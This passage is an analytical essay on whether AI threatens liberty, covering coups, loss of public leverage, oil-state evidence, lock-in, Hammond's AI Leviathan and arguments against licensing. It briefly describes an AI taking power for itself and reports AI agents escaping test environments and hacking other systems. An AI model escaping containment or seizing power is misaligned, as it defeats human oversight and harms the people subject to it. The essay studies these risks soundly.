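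A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI with the takeover while having few humans to check it, so a disobedient AI could easily take power for itself. That risk should deter a cautious plotter, but perhaps not one who expects a rival to try first.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that today's autocracies are limited by how inhumane the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that AI would remove this limit. He worries most about four tools: autonomous weapons, surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice. He writes that a large enough drone army could follow every citizen, and that AI reading all electronic communications might produce a list of everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

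Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with strong AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". He wants democracies to use AI for defence, but never for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda.

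Amodei has a commercial interest in some of these conclusions. His company, Anthropic, supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and the ban he wants on selling advanced chips to China would hold back its Chinese competitors. The technology news site The Decoder objects that Anthropic's products could help strengthen autocracy at home. Its model Claude runs in classified networks through partners such as the data company Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to track down migrants. This doesn't breach Amodei's red lines, as The Decoder accepts, but it illustrates how hard it is to give a government AI for use only against foreign enemies.

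The most extreme version of the argument assumes a superintelligence that does exactly what its operators want. Suppose a military research agency builds one and the head of the project decides to keep control of it. The AI could defeat the army if the president sent it, and nobody could enforce a law that Congress passed to stop the project. Elections and rights would then survive only if whoever controlled the AI chose to keep them, in a democracy as much as in a dictatorship. People who find this argument convincing see two main ways to prevent that outcome. Progress might be slow enough for many groups to have comparable AI, or developers might train the AI to refuse orders that violate civil liberties, under rules that let outsiders inspect the training.

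This conclusion follows fairly directly if one group has an overwhelming lead and nobody notices in time, but both conditions are doubtful. Governments watch projects this important closely, and they would probably step in before the AI was strong enough to resist. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, but he could not have used them to rule America, because the soldiers who guarded and delivered them took orders from someone else. A superintelligence might guard itself, so this precedent is only partly reassuring.

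### A gradual loss of leverage

People can lose their leverage over their rulers without anyone planning a coup. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, governments adopt AI because it is cheaper than officials, rival states are using it, and it doesn't take bribes or build its own power base. Crime may fall and public services may improve. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. By the time citizens object, the state no longer needs their cooperation and can predict their protests.

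Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI profits and share them out, could shift the problem from the economy to the state. People who once funded the government would live on its payments, giving it economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues consider both "relative disempowerment", in which people are rich but have little influence, and an absolute form, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

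Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can help remove a government. When AI does the work, the economic reason disappears. They call the resulting loss of any incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse". They answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by saying that this demand may outlast the incentive to pay for schools.

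If governments come to draw as much of their revenue from AI companies and their suppliers as some states now draw from oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse has begun. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD governments in 2022. This share is a useful measure of how much a state depends on its people's work, though Norway's example suggests that it is a poor guide to how the state will treat them.

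### Neglect or control

Even if the argument so far is right and a ruler no longer needs the population, the ruler won't necessarily watch them. Monitoring takes some effort, and a ruler with no use for people might stop funding their schools and leave them alone.

Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), helps to explain the choice. The "selectorate" is everyone with some potential say in who rules, and the "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the ruler must keep. In a democracy the coalition may be close to half the voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few thousand officers and officials.

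The size of the coalition a ruler depends on determines how the ruler buys its support. Suppose a clean water system costs £500 million and is worth £1,000 to each person. If the ruler depends on 10,000 supporters, giving each of them £1,000 costs only £10 million, so the ruler pays them and doesn't build the system. If the ruler depends on a million supporters, the payments would cost £1 billion, so the water system is cheaper, and everyone else benefits from it too. AI would shrink the coalition by replacing soldiers and officials, which would push rulers towards paying a few supporters instead of providing services that benefit everyone.

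The theory also covers what a ruler must pay for loyalty. In a simplified version, let R be the state's revenue, S the size of the selectorate and W the size of the coalition. A challenger promises to divide all the revenue among W supporters. Anyone who defects has a W/S chance of being one of them and receiving R/W, so defecting is worth R/S on average. The ruler must pay each of the W current supporters that much, for a total of R × W/S. With 10,000 supporters drawn from a million candidates, the total is only 1% of revenue, because each supporter is easy to replace.

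An AI-backed ruler might have a coalition that is much harder to manage. If only 20 people could operate the system and the ruler needed ten of them, the same formula would give those ten half the revenue. They would also be best placed to take over. The ruler would therefore have good reason to watch engineers and security chiefs very closely, but less reason to watch a farmer. Surveillance would spread to the wider public if those rivals could recruit help there, or if the ruler couldn't tell who was working with them.

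Need and fear therefore have to be considered separately.

| | People can't threaten the ruler | People can threaten the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler needs their work | Schools, roads and some freedom, because they raise output | Concessions, or repression that leaves the economy running |
| The ruler doesn't need their work | Neglect | Payments, surveillance, or both |

AI moves a country towards the bottom row. It also moves the country towards the left if drones make revolt hopeless, but towards the right if ordinary people can use AI to build weapons. The second possibility connects this argument to the danger-first argument, because the easier it is for individuals to do irreversible harm, the riskier it is for a ruler to ignore them.

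The cheaper surveillance becomes, the less a ruler has to fear overthrow before monitoring everyone is worthwhile. Suppose a ruler of 50 million people values staying in power at $200 billion. At Bostrom's figure of $140 per person, monitoring everyone costs $7 billion a year, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of overthrow by more than 3.5 percentage points. At $5 per person, the cost falls to $250 million, and a reduction of just over 0.125 points is enough. A ruler whose chance of overthrow was only 1 in 1,000 a year would still not gain from it. But rulers seldom know that they are so safe, and many would pay for the reassurance. Rulers seem likely to neglect people rather than monitor them only where those people are poor, disarmed and unable to help a rival.

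### The evidence from oil states

The closest existing examples of governments that don't need their people's work are those funded by oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. He found at least tentative support for three explanations: oil money lets governments keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for internal security, and it brings growth without the education and new kinds of work that help people to organise. According to his 2015 review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, hundreds of studies of the "political resource curse" followed.

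Haber and Menaldo challenged the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states may be autocratic for reasons that predate their oil, and a dictatorship with little other industry will look dependent on oil even if oil had no effect on its politics. To address these problems, they used data going back to 1800 and statistical models to track changes within each country over time. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. They judged that only eight of 53 resource-reliant countries might have suffered from the resource curse.

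Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of the producers, and at five times the rate of those producing over $500 of oil per person a year. They also objected that the count of 53 countries lacked a proper comparison. Most of the 53 had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further in the same period.

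Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, mostly in the 1970s. Ross was defending his own earlier result, and some political scientists still attribute the pattern to events particular to the Middle East and North Africa. But the explanation makes sense, and it matters for AI because a government gains independence from its people only if it collects the profits. Most countries have no leading AI company, so their governments may need taxpayers for longer than the American or Chinese governments do.

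The studies are also too narrow to support the whole AI argument. They mainly test whether oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic, rather than whether it destroys democracies, and none measures how closely governments watch people. Drago and Laine cite research in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic escaped the harm. Norway, for example, had honest courts and a working democracy before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen.

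Oman is a better test of what a ruler does with people whose work he doesn't need. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, used British diplomatic records to trace decisions there. When oil was discovered in the 1960s, Sultan Said refused to share the money. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schooling bred rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." By 1970, a Marxist revolt in the south threatened to spread to the whole country, and his son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Qaboos wanted development partly to prevent a revolution, and the number of schools rose from three in 1970 to 68 in 1973. The rebels had lost by 1976.

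Equatorial Guinea had similar oil wealth per person to Oman, but the president's small circle kept the money and the state did little beyond security. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 but were still 109 in 2010.

Eibl and Hertog tested whether Oman was typical by comparing oil states that faced a mass movement seeking to take over the central government with a statistical combination of similar states that didn't. In the 15 years after the threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the threatened oil states. They found no consistent benefit in countries without oil, or where the rebels wanted to break away. Oil revenue let governments pay for both schools and soldiers. In 1975, Qaboos was still spending 45% of a much larger budget on defence and security.

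So fear of the people led to generosity but not freedom. This fits a refinement of selectorate theory by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who argued in 2009 that rulers with unearned income respond to revolt by suppressing whatever helps people coordinate. Such a ruler can build clinics and still ban newspapers. It also suggests that AI might remove the reason to build clinics. If drones and surveillance had made the revolt hopeless from the start, Sultan Said might have stayed in power without sharing his money.

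Drago and Laine expect this, and add that rulers who buy off their people can always return to repression. Eibl and Hertog think welfare lasts longer, because cutting it gives the opposition something to organise around. That protects welfare today, but would do so less if the state could detect opposition before it organised. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that handing out a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing out a small share can trigger it. A ruler who wanted to avoid conflict might therefore either pay people well or pay them nothing and rely on force.

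### Why such a regime might last

Most past dictatorships eventually weakened or ended, partly because dictators die. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession is the great weakness of totalitarian rule. Successors may not share the founder's beliefs and have often lived in fear of him, so they may loosen his system, as Khrushchev did with Stalin's and Deng did with Mao's. Caplan thinks life-extending technology for leaders would remove this weakness, and a world government would remove another by leaving no freer neighbours to serve as an example.

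AI could solve the succession problem without keeping anyone alive. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, could preserve a detailed set of goals for millions of years or more. A founder's values drift as people retell and reinterpret them, but computers can store exact copies in many places and correct any errors. An AI that understood those values could apply them to new cases. Other copies of the AI could check its decisions against the original and replace it if it had changed. If AI also ran the police and the army, people who doubted the founder's values could not take control of those forces by replacing ageing officials.

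Changes in the risk of each succession compound over time. Suppose a regime changes leader every 25 years and has an even chance of loosening its control each time. It has about a 6% chance of surviving four successions intact. If AI cut the risk to 5% each time, the chance would be about 81%.

Lock-in still needs a lot to go right for the regime. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the AI reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, and that nobody outside is strong enough to interfere. The founders would also have to agree on those goals, which is difficult for any group whose members distrust each other. A system made of copies could fail everywhere at once if it had an undiscovered flaw. But even a regime that fell long before a million years had passed would exert a worrying degree of control if it outlasted everyone who remembers how to run a free country.

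### Rivals, voters and everyone who would lose

If several companies and governments keep strong AI, and open-weight models stay only months behind, no one may be able to overpower everyone else. Drago and Laine see a hopeful precedent in the shift from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so Bronze Age armies relied on a small elite in chariots, but power spread out again once there was enough iron to arm large numbers of ordinary men. AI models are even easier to copy than iron tools, but the chips and electricity needed to run a billion copies are not, so it isn't clear whether AI would spread power as iron did or concentrate it as bronze did.

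Rivalry between states may also fail to protect their people. Amodei describes a world split into autocratic blocs, each with AI strong enough to deter the others and repress its own population. Competition between states may even make this more likely, since a government that spends money on people it doesn't need could fall behind a rival that saves the money. Rival AI owners within the same country offer more protection, because a citizen in trouble with one can turn to another, and any of them can expose a coup.

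A second counterargument is that economic usefulness can't be the only reason states look after people. Pensioners produce little and seldom fight, yet rich democracies spend about 8% of GDP on public pensions, because pensioners vote, younger people expect to grow old, and most people care about their parents. AI doesn't directly remove any of these reasons. If it also made the economy grow tenfold, giving everyone today's average income would take only a tenth of output. But pensioners are safe partly because working people run the courts, count the votes and would object if the government cancelled an election. There has not yet been a democracy in which almost everyone, like pensioners today, produces little and seldom fights.

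The best reason for optimism is that a takeover by a dozen people would be bad for nearly everyone else, including most generals, ministers, billionaires and AI engineers. Plotters would need many of these powerful people to hand over weapons, data centres and passwords before machines could replace them. A general asked to buy robot soldiers that obey only the president, for example, would have a strong reason to refuse.

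This works much better against a coup than against a gradual loss of public leverage. Each ministry that replaces its clerks with AI improves its service and removes only a tiny part of the public's leverage. The ministry doesn't bear that loss, so it is a negative externality of the kind described earlier, and possibly an irreversible one. Parliaments could require human consent for the most important decisions, such as using force against citizens or postponing an election, but they would have to do so while soldiers and officials can still refuse to cooperate with a government that ignores the rule.

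## The case that AI upsets the balance between state and society

The third position holds that AI could threaten liberty by pushing a country out of either side of the narrow corridor, where the powers of state and society are balanced. The state could be too weak to stop a mass killer, as Bostrom worries, or obedient AI soldiers could make it too strong to resist, as others fear.

### Why the corridor is narrow

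Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) define liberty in *The Narrow Corridor* mainly as people's ability to make their own choices without fear of violence or unreasonable punishment. A state has to enforce laws, or people will prey on each other. But a state with police and an army can prey on people too, so society must be organised well enough to resist it. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that checks inside government are enough, and illustrate the problem with the Sumerian epic of Gilgamesh, in which the gods create a rival to restrain a tyrannical king but the two soon become friends.

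This argument uses the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, Leviathan. A despotic Leviathan dominates society, an absent one is too weak to keep order, and a "shackled" one is strong but under society's control.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, use Prussia as their example of a despotic state. In 1653 its ruler, Frederick William, persuaded the Estates, the assemblies that approved taxes, to grant him 530,000 thalers over six years. His own officials would collect the money, which let him start building a bureaucracy. He then taxed without the Estates' consent and took away their militias, and his government arrested or intimidated their leaders. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters.

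Montenegro is their example of a weak state. Its ruling bishop could not coerce the clans, and when Bishop Njegoš tried to build a state in the 1840s, they revolted. His successor, Prince Danilo, set off another revolt by trying to raise taxes in 1853, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860. The clans remained independent, but their blood feuds continued.

The same article explains the corridor with a mathematical model. The state has strength s and society has strength x, each between 0 and 1. The state wins a conflict if s ≥ x + σ, where σ is luck, which favours neither side on average. Suppose luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two sides are equal, an extra 0.1 of strength raises the state's chance of winning from 50% to 69%. If the state is already 0.5 ahead, the same increase raises its chance only from 99.4% to 99.9%. Society, 0.5 behind, would raise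 its chance only from 0.6% to 2.3%. So both sides invest heavily when they are evenly matched, and much less when they are not.

The state and society also lose strength unless they keep rebuilding it, which takes more effort when they have little to start with. Countries therefore tend towards one of three outcomes: a strong state with a strong society, a fairly strong state over a powerless society, or a fairly strong society with no state. Acemoglu and Robinson call the continuing competition between evenly matched sides the "Red Queen effect", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place.

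The model surprisingly implies that states become most capable when society can resist them. The historical evidence for this is thin. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that taxes took about 10% of national income in Switzerland in 1860 and 5% in Prussia. But the recorded Swiss figure is 1.8% and covers only the central government. They had no figures for the cantons, which levied most of the taxes, and their estimate relies partly on data that begin in 1965.

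More important for AI, the same shock can push countries in opposite directions. The threat of war helped the Swiss cantons unite under institutions they controlled, but it helped Prussia's rulers crush the Estates. In Montenegro, it never produced much of a state.

### The X-ray glasses

The economist Samuel Hammond applied the corridor to AI in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He asks what would happen if everyone suddenly had cheap glasses that could see through walls and clothes. Someone might spot a friend's tumour early, but nobody would have any privacy.

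Hammond thinks society could respond to the glasses in three ways. People could change their norms and get used to being seen naked. They could adapt by wearing lead underwear and building thicker walls. Or the government could ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear to enforce the ban. The glasses stand for AI, and he considers the comparison almost literal, since researchers in 2022 used WiFi signals to reconstruct the positions of people's bodies.

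He rules out voluntary restraint because the glasses create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off. Suppose two neighbours would each gain 2 from wearing the glasses and lose 5 if the other wore them. Whatever one does, the other is better off by 2 with the glasses on. So both wear them and end up at −3, although both would be at zero if neither did.

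This works only because Hammond assumes the glasses are nearly undetectable. When Google sold glasses with a camera in 2013 and 2014, some bars banned them and strangers insulted the wearers. Google stopped selling them to the public in January 2015. Social pressure can restrain people if others can see what they are doing, but nobody can see a program analysing an ordinary video on someone's laptop.

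Hammond argues that it doesn't help much that most people wouldn't use such a tool to hurt anyone, because of what the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the "minority rule", by which a small group that won't compromise can set the rules for everyone. Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. Similarly, a few terrorists brought about tighter security for every air passenger after September 2001.

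The peanut comparison is weaker than it looks. Schools ban peanuts because the other children can easily do without them, while most restaurants keep serving them and warn their customers. A dangerous minority sets the rules for everyone only if the precaution is a small burden or the harm is enormous. Surveillance takes away a lot of freedom, so Hammond has to assume either severe harms, as Bostrom does, or a public that doesn't much mind being watched.

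### A surveillance state or private enclaves

Hammond foresees two ways out of the corridor. In one, governments see AI as a threat to their authority and build an "AI Leviathan", which restores order with constant surveillance and a social credit system that scores people's behaviour. In the other, governments fail to keep up, and private organisations keep people safe instead.

He thinks America would by default go the second way. In the second *AI and Leviathan* essay, he imagines an almost perfect lie detector. The Fifth Amendment, which protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves, would limit how the police could use the detector, but it doesn't bind private employers. A separate law bans employers from forcing staff to take lie detector tests, but nobody could enforce it if employers could detect lies from a secret recording of someone's face. Constitutional rights would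 therefore push the most intrusive monitoring into the private sector. Companies also adopt AI faster than governments do.

The third essay describes where this might lead. By the late 2030s, neighbourhoods buy drones and link their doorbell cameras, and residents get an alert when a camera recognises a known burglar's walk. After 2040, some cities become company towns. Checkpoints scan every car for contraband and record who is inside, the city tests its sewage for engineered diseases, and most people who can't afford private security go outside only to travel between secure zones. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, examine the same two dangers in public administration.

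Hammond uses Uber as his model for the transfer of power, but he overstates how far it moved the governance of taxis in New York from a public commission to competing platforms. Uber took most of the customers, but the city kept much of its power over the company. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses Uber's drivers, and in 2018 the city capped the number of cars and set minimum pay.

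### How real is the right to leave?

Life in an enclave could be as closely controlled as under a police state, even though the enclaves might look freer because no single authority runs them all. On the scale used earlier, the controllers of such a city would cover everyone inside it, see more of their conduct than the Stasi did and act within seconds. They would be a landlord, who can evict people, and platforms, which can cut them off. Hammond expects network providers to refuse service to users they haven't vetted, and it would be hard to work or rent a home without a connection.

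Control without a state is also very old. Acemoglu and Robinson write of a "cage of norms", which MIT News describes as the restrictive arrangements stateless societies use to avoid widespread violence. In *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, they give the example of the Tiv, a Nigerian people who used accusations of witchcraft to weaken anyone who gained too much power.

Hammond answers that people who dislike a private organisation's rules "can always move, quit, or leave". That is true of a casino's customers, but leaving a home is harder. In the 1880s the railway-carriage maker George Pullman built a town near Chicago for his workers, and his company could evict tenants on ten days' notice. When it cut wages but not rents in the depression of 1893, the workers could have left, but few had anywhere better to go. They went on strike instead, and federal troops helped break the strike.

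In a world of enclaves, anyone who leaves one has to get into another. Suppose each enclave turns away 5% of applicants. If three nearby enclaves judge people independently, all three refuse only one applicant in 8,000. If they all use the same database, they all refuse one in 20, and an error in the database could get someone refused everywhere. Enclaves would have reason to share data, since each wants to know whom the others have expelled, and small ones would probably buy their screening from the same few suppliers.

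Competition would still protect some people. An engineer whom several cities want could insist on privacy, and a city that treated residents badly would lose rent. But competition would protect people roughly in proportion to what they can pay. If AI did most of the work, as the previous section supposed, many people would have little to bargain with.

Courts could protect them too. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that a company town couldn't punish a Jehovah's Witness for handing out leaflets on its pavement, because a town open to the public had to respect freedom of speech and religion even if a company owned it. Later courts have applied that ruling narrowly, and a gated city might argue that it isn't open to the public. Still, the Constitution can apply to a privately owned city, provided a government remains that can enforce the court's judgment.

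Enclaves also can't do what Bostrom wants a state to do. A checkpoint may keep out burglars, but a virus released outside will eventually get in. A group of gated cities would need a common authority to prevent that, and the authority would need power over the land between them.

### The printing press and the English Civil War

Hammond expects AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press. He argues that in England the press spread dissent, helped religious radicals find each other and made people more aware of how differently their neighbours thought. Conflict escalated into civil war and the execution of the king in 1649.

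The evidence supports parts of this account. Printers produced several times as many titles in 1642, when the English Civil War began, as in 1639, and the London bookseller George Thomason collected over 20,000 pamphlets, newsbooks and other items between 1640 and 1661. Much of this material came from people the old censors would have silenced.

But Hammond wrongly dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, when Parliament was trying to restore them. They collapsed in 1641, after Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the royal court that had enforced censorship. By then Charles I had lost a war against the Scots and had been forced to recall Parliament because he needed money. The flood of print was therefore partly a result of the political breakdown, though it probably made a settlement harder.

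Historians disagree about how much print contributed to the English Civil War. Conrad Russell explained the war mainly by religious division, the crown's shortage of money and the difficulty of ruling England, Scotland and Ireland together. Others give print a larger role, but Jason Peacey has shown that politicians sponsored and directed much of the propaganda, so the press wasn't simply a tool that society used against the state.

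In France, printers produced around 5,000 pamphlets during the Fronde, a series of revolts between 1648 and 1653. Many of them attacked the chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin. The monarchy won, and Louis XIV went on to rule with fewer restraints than before. So similar technology accompanied a king's execution in England and a stronger monarchy in France, much as one would expect from Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

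The analogy also doesn't support Hammond's forecast for America very well. He says the press ultimately drove the consolidation of the nation-state, but he expects AI to break it up. He also cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who found that railways and the telegraph helped the US federal bureaucracy grow in the 19th century because politicians could monitor distant officials more easily. AI makes monitoring easier still, and it makes society more legible, meaning easier for those who govern to see and measure. This evidence suggests that government would grow. Hammond expects the opposite because of constitutional rights and slow adoption, neither of which comes from the history of printing.

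### The forecasts so far

In September 2023, Hammond predicted what would happen if the American government barely adapted. Several of his forecasts for 2024 to 2027 look accurate. He said science would start to accelerate, and djbinder (December 2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. He also expected AI agents to leak onto the internet and infect computers. According to Reuters (December 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. That is close to his forecast, though he had in mind something like the Morris worm, a program that spread itself across the early internet in 1988.

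He also predicted a global rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications. Governments have restricted chip exports, but the leading American AI developers are still in private hands. His forecast that most online content would be synthetic is hard to check, because no software reliably identifies AI writing.

The forecasts for 2028 to 2031 aren't due yet, but some already look doubtful. Hammond expected the gap between open and proprietary models to widen, but it seems to have narrowed. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 took about 16 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, while the best open model in December 2026 was about three months behind on Raschka's measure. If that lasts, dangerous abilities will spread faster than he thought. He also expected the biggest models to prove "eminently controllable", and the escaped agents are evidence against that. His forecast that a handful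 of companies would pass a trillion dollars in value was safe, since five American companies were already worth that much when he wrote.

His forecast about government matters most for the corridor. He thought that by 2028 to 2031 the most powerful models would have to undergo safety evaluations, and that Congress would panic but pass little of use. The executive branch acted sooner than that. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A government that can do this is not getting weaker, at least in relation to large companies it can easily find. It would have had much less success with a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

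Hammond doesn't expect regulators to lose control until 2032 to 2035, or private cities to replace public ones until after 2040. Most of the evidence so far therefore concerns the technology, and his predictions about institutions, the distinctive part of his theory, remain almost untested.

### What would count against the theory?

A theory that allows for both tyranny and collapse may be able to fit any outcome. Police buying facial recognition would be evidence that AI strengthens the state, while a gated suburb buying it would be evidence that AI weakens the state. Acemoglu and Robinson's model is easier to refute. It implies that if two countries have equally strong societies and the same shock favours the state, the one whose state was stronger to begin with is more likely to become despotic. Researchers could test this by ranking countries now and checking the results in ten years.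 Hammond's argument is testable too, since it would count against him if AI spread everywhere and most democracies stayed about as free as before.

The ranking would be difficult, because nobody agrees on how to measure the strength of a society. Economists used historical data on state capacity to test whether a balance between state and society predicts that both will grow stronger, and found very little evidence that it does. Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, argues that the categories of state and society need to be broken down further and that some examples contradict the book's thesis. McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, finds the theory too mechanical and thinks it underrates the role of liberal ideas in making the modern world.

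Dixit's objection is especially a problem for Hammond, who counts companies as part of society, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson define society as the people outside the elite. By their definition, transferring power from a city council to a landlord doesn't strengthen society. Such transfers would replace one large shackled Leviathan with many small despotic ones, and the people inside them would need some way to restrain their landlords.

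AI may also strengthen state and society together. In a later interview, the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, Hammond himself said that AI helps security agencies collect data but could also give individuals the abilities of a CIA agent. He also called "some kind of surveillance state" probably inevitable and said the question was how to limit and govern it. Acemoglu and Robinson advise that society should organise more if the state takes on more. They add that the proper scope of the state depends less on externalities than on whether society can control it. By that standard, a ban on selling the glasses would be better than an agency that inspects everyone's eyewear, even if inspection caught more voyeurs, because the public could oversee the ban much more closely.

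In the model, adding 0.2 to both sides leaves the gap between them unchanged, so a country could stay in the corridor while AI transformed it. But society's strength comes partly from people's ability to organise and partly from what they can withhold, such as their labour. AI can help a tenants' group read a thousand-page bill or challenge an eviction, but it makes a strike less effective if machines can do the strikers' jobs. The balance might also be lost if the police had good AI five years before defence lawyers and journalists did, because in the model a side that has fallen far behind has little reason to keep trying.

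## The case that fear of AI is what threatens liberty

The first three positions treat AI itself as the danger, while people who hold the fourth worry more about the reaction to it. They expect governments and companies to use fear of an AI catastrophe to justify licences, bans and monitoring, and they think these measures are more likely to concentrate power than the technology alone.

The writers who distrust plans to give a small group control of AI for everyone's safety disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, writes in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that AI is a new type of mind that could replace humans as the planet's dominant species.

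### Restrictions that have to grow

In 2023, researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for the strongest models and ways to enforce them, including licences. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, replied that nobody can make a general-purpose tool impossible to misuse, just as nobody can make a pen that can't be used to write a blackmail letter. A developer who must prevent all misuse therefore has to keep the full model private and sell the public a narrow service. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study how it works and use it to build the next one. The more powerful AI becomes, the bigger their advantage, and the harder everyone else will try to steal the model, train their own, or get a job at the company or the licensing board.

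Howard also thinks the rules would be impossible to enforce without watching everybody's computers. Gaming computers contain the same kind of chip that developers use to train AI, and volunteers could pool these computers over the internet. This argument looks less convincing for the strongest models, which need ever larger data centres, than for models a year or two behind.

Licensing could fail and still concentrate power, because licences could keep strong AI from a small university without keeping it from a thief or a rich government.

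Howard argues less convincingly that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The AI agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other systems before any customer was involved. Howard could count testing as use, but regulating use would then include inspecting what developers do in their own laboratories.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Writing again for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, they argue that it was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government trying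 to keep the capability scarce would have to go beyond export controls by requiring licences, limiting open-weight models and perhaps controlling what researchers may publish.

They call such interventions "extraordinary". An intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to harms that people expect but nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. It needs a stronger justification when it meets more of these criteria or when a less restrictive alternative exists. The Commerce Department's action in June 2026, which made Anthropic withdraw two models, seems to rank high on all three criteria. Bostrom's freedom tags would rank as high as possible on the first two, but a parliament could still adopt them through ordinary lawmaking.

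The test of responsibility is the most debatable. Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider a company directly responsible for the misuse of a tool it builds. An economist might answer that if the company profits while strangers bear the risk, it creates a negative externality, as a factory does when its smoke pollutes the air.

Their historical examples only partly support the fear that such powers keep expanding. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a draft US bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the law that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, until courts and later officials undid the restrictions. In both cases officials overreached and other institutions stopped them. Dynamite is a stronger example,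 since the terrorism that followed its invention helped expand FBI surveillance.

### Defences instead of restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience instead, which means reducing the damage a capability can do by strengthening defences across society. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. The model can't distinguish this email from ordinary marketing, so training it to refuse harmful requests won't help much. An email filter, a browser that blocks the fake login page or a well-trained employee can stop the attack whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Biological attacks require physical materials and equipment, so suppliers of synthetic DNA can help prevent them by screening orders.

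For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan say these tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They admit that earlier transitions in computer security were rough, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

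In much of their 2025 essay, they argue that AI will change the economy slowly, because organisations take decades to reorganise around a new technology. Slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, and in 2026 they say that an attacker needn't wait for any organisation to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do.

Most of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would be useful whatever happens with AI. The exception is spreading strong AI widely, including through open models. They accept that this would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to do it cautiously and be ready to change course.

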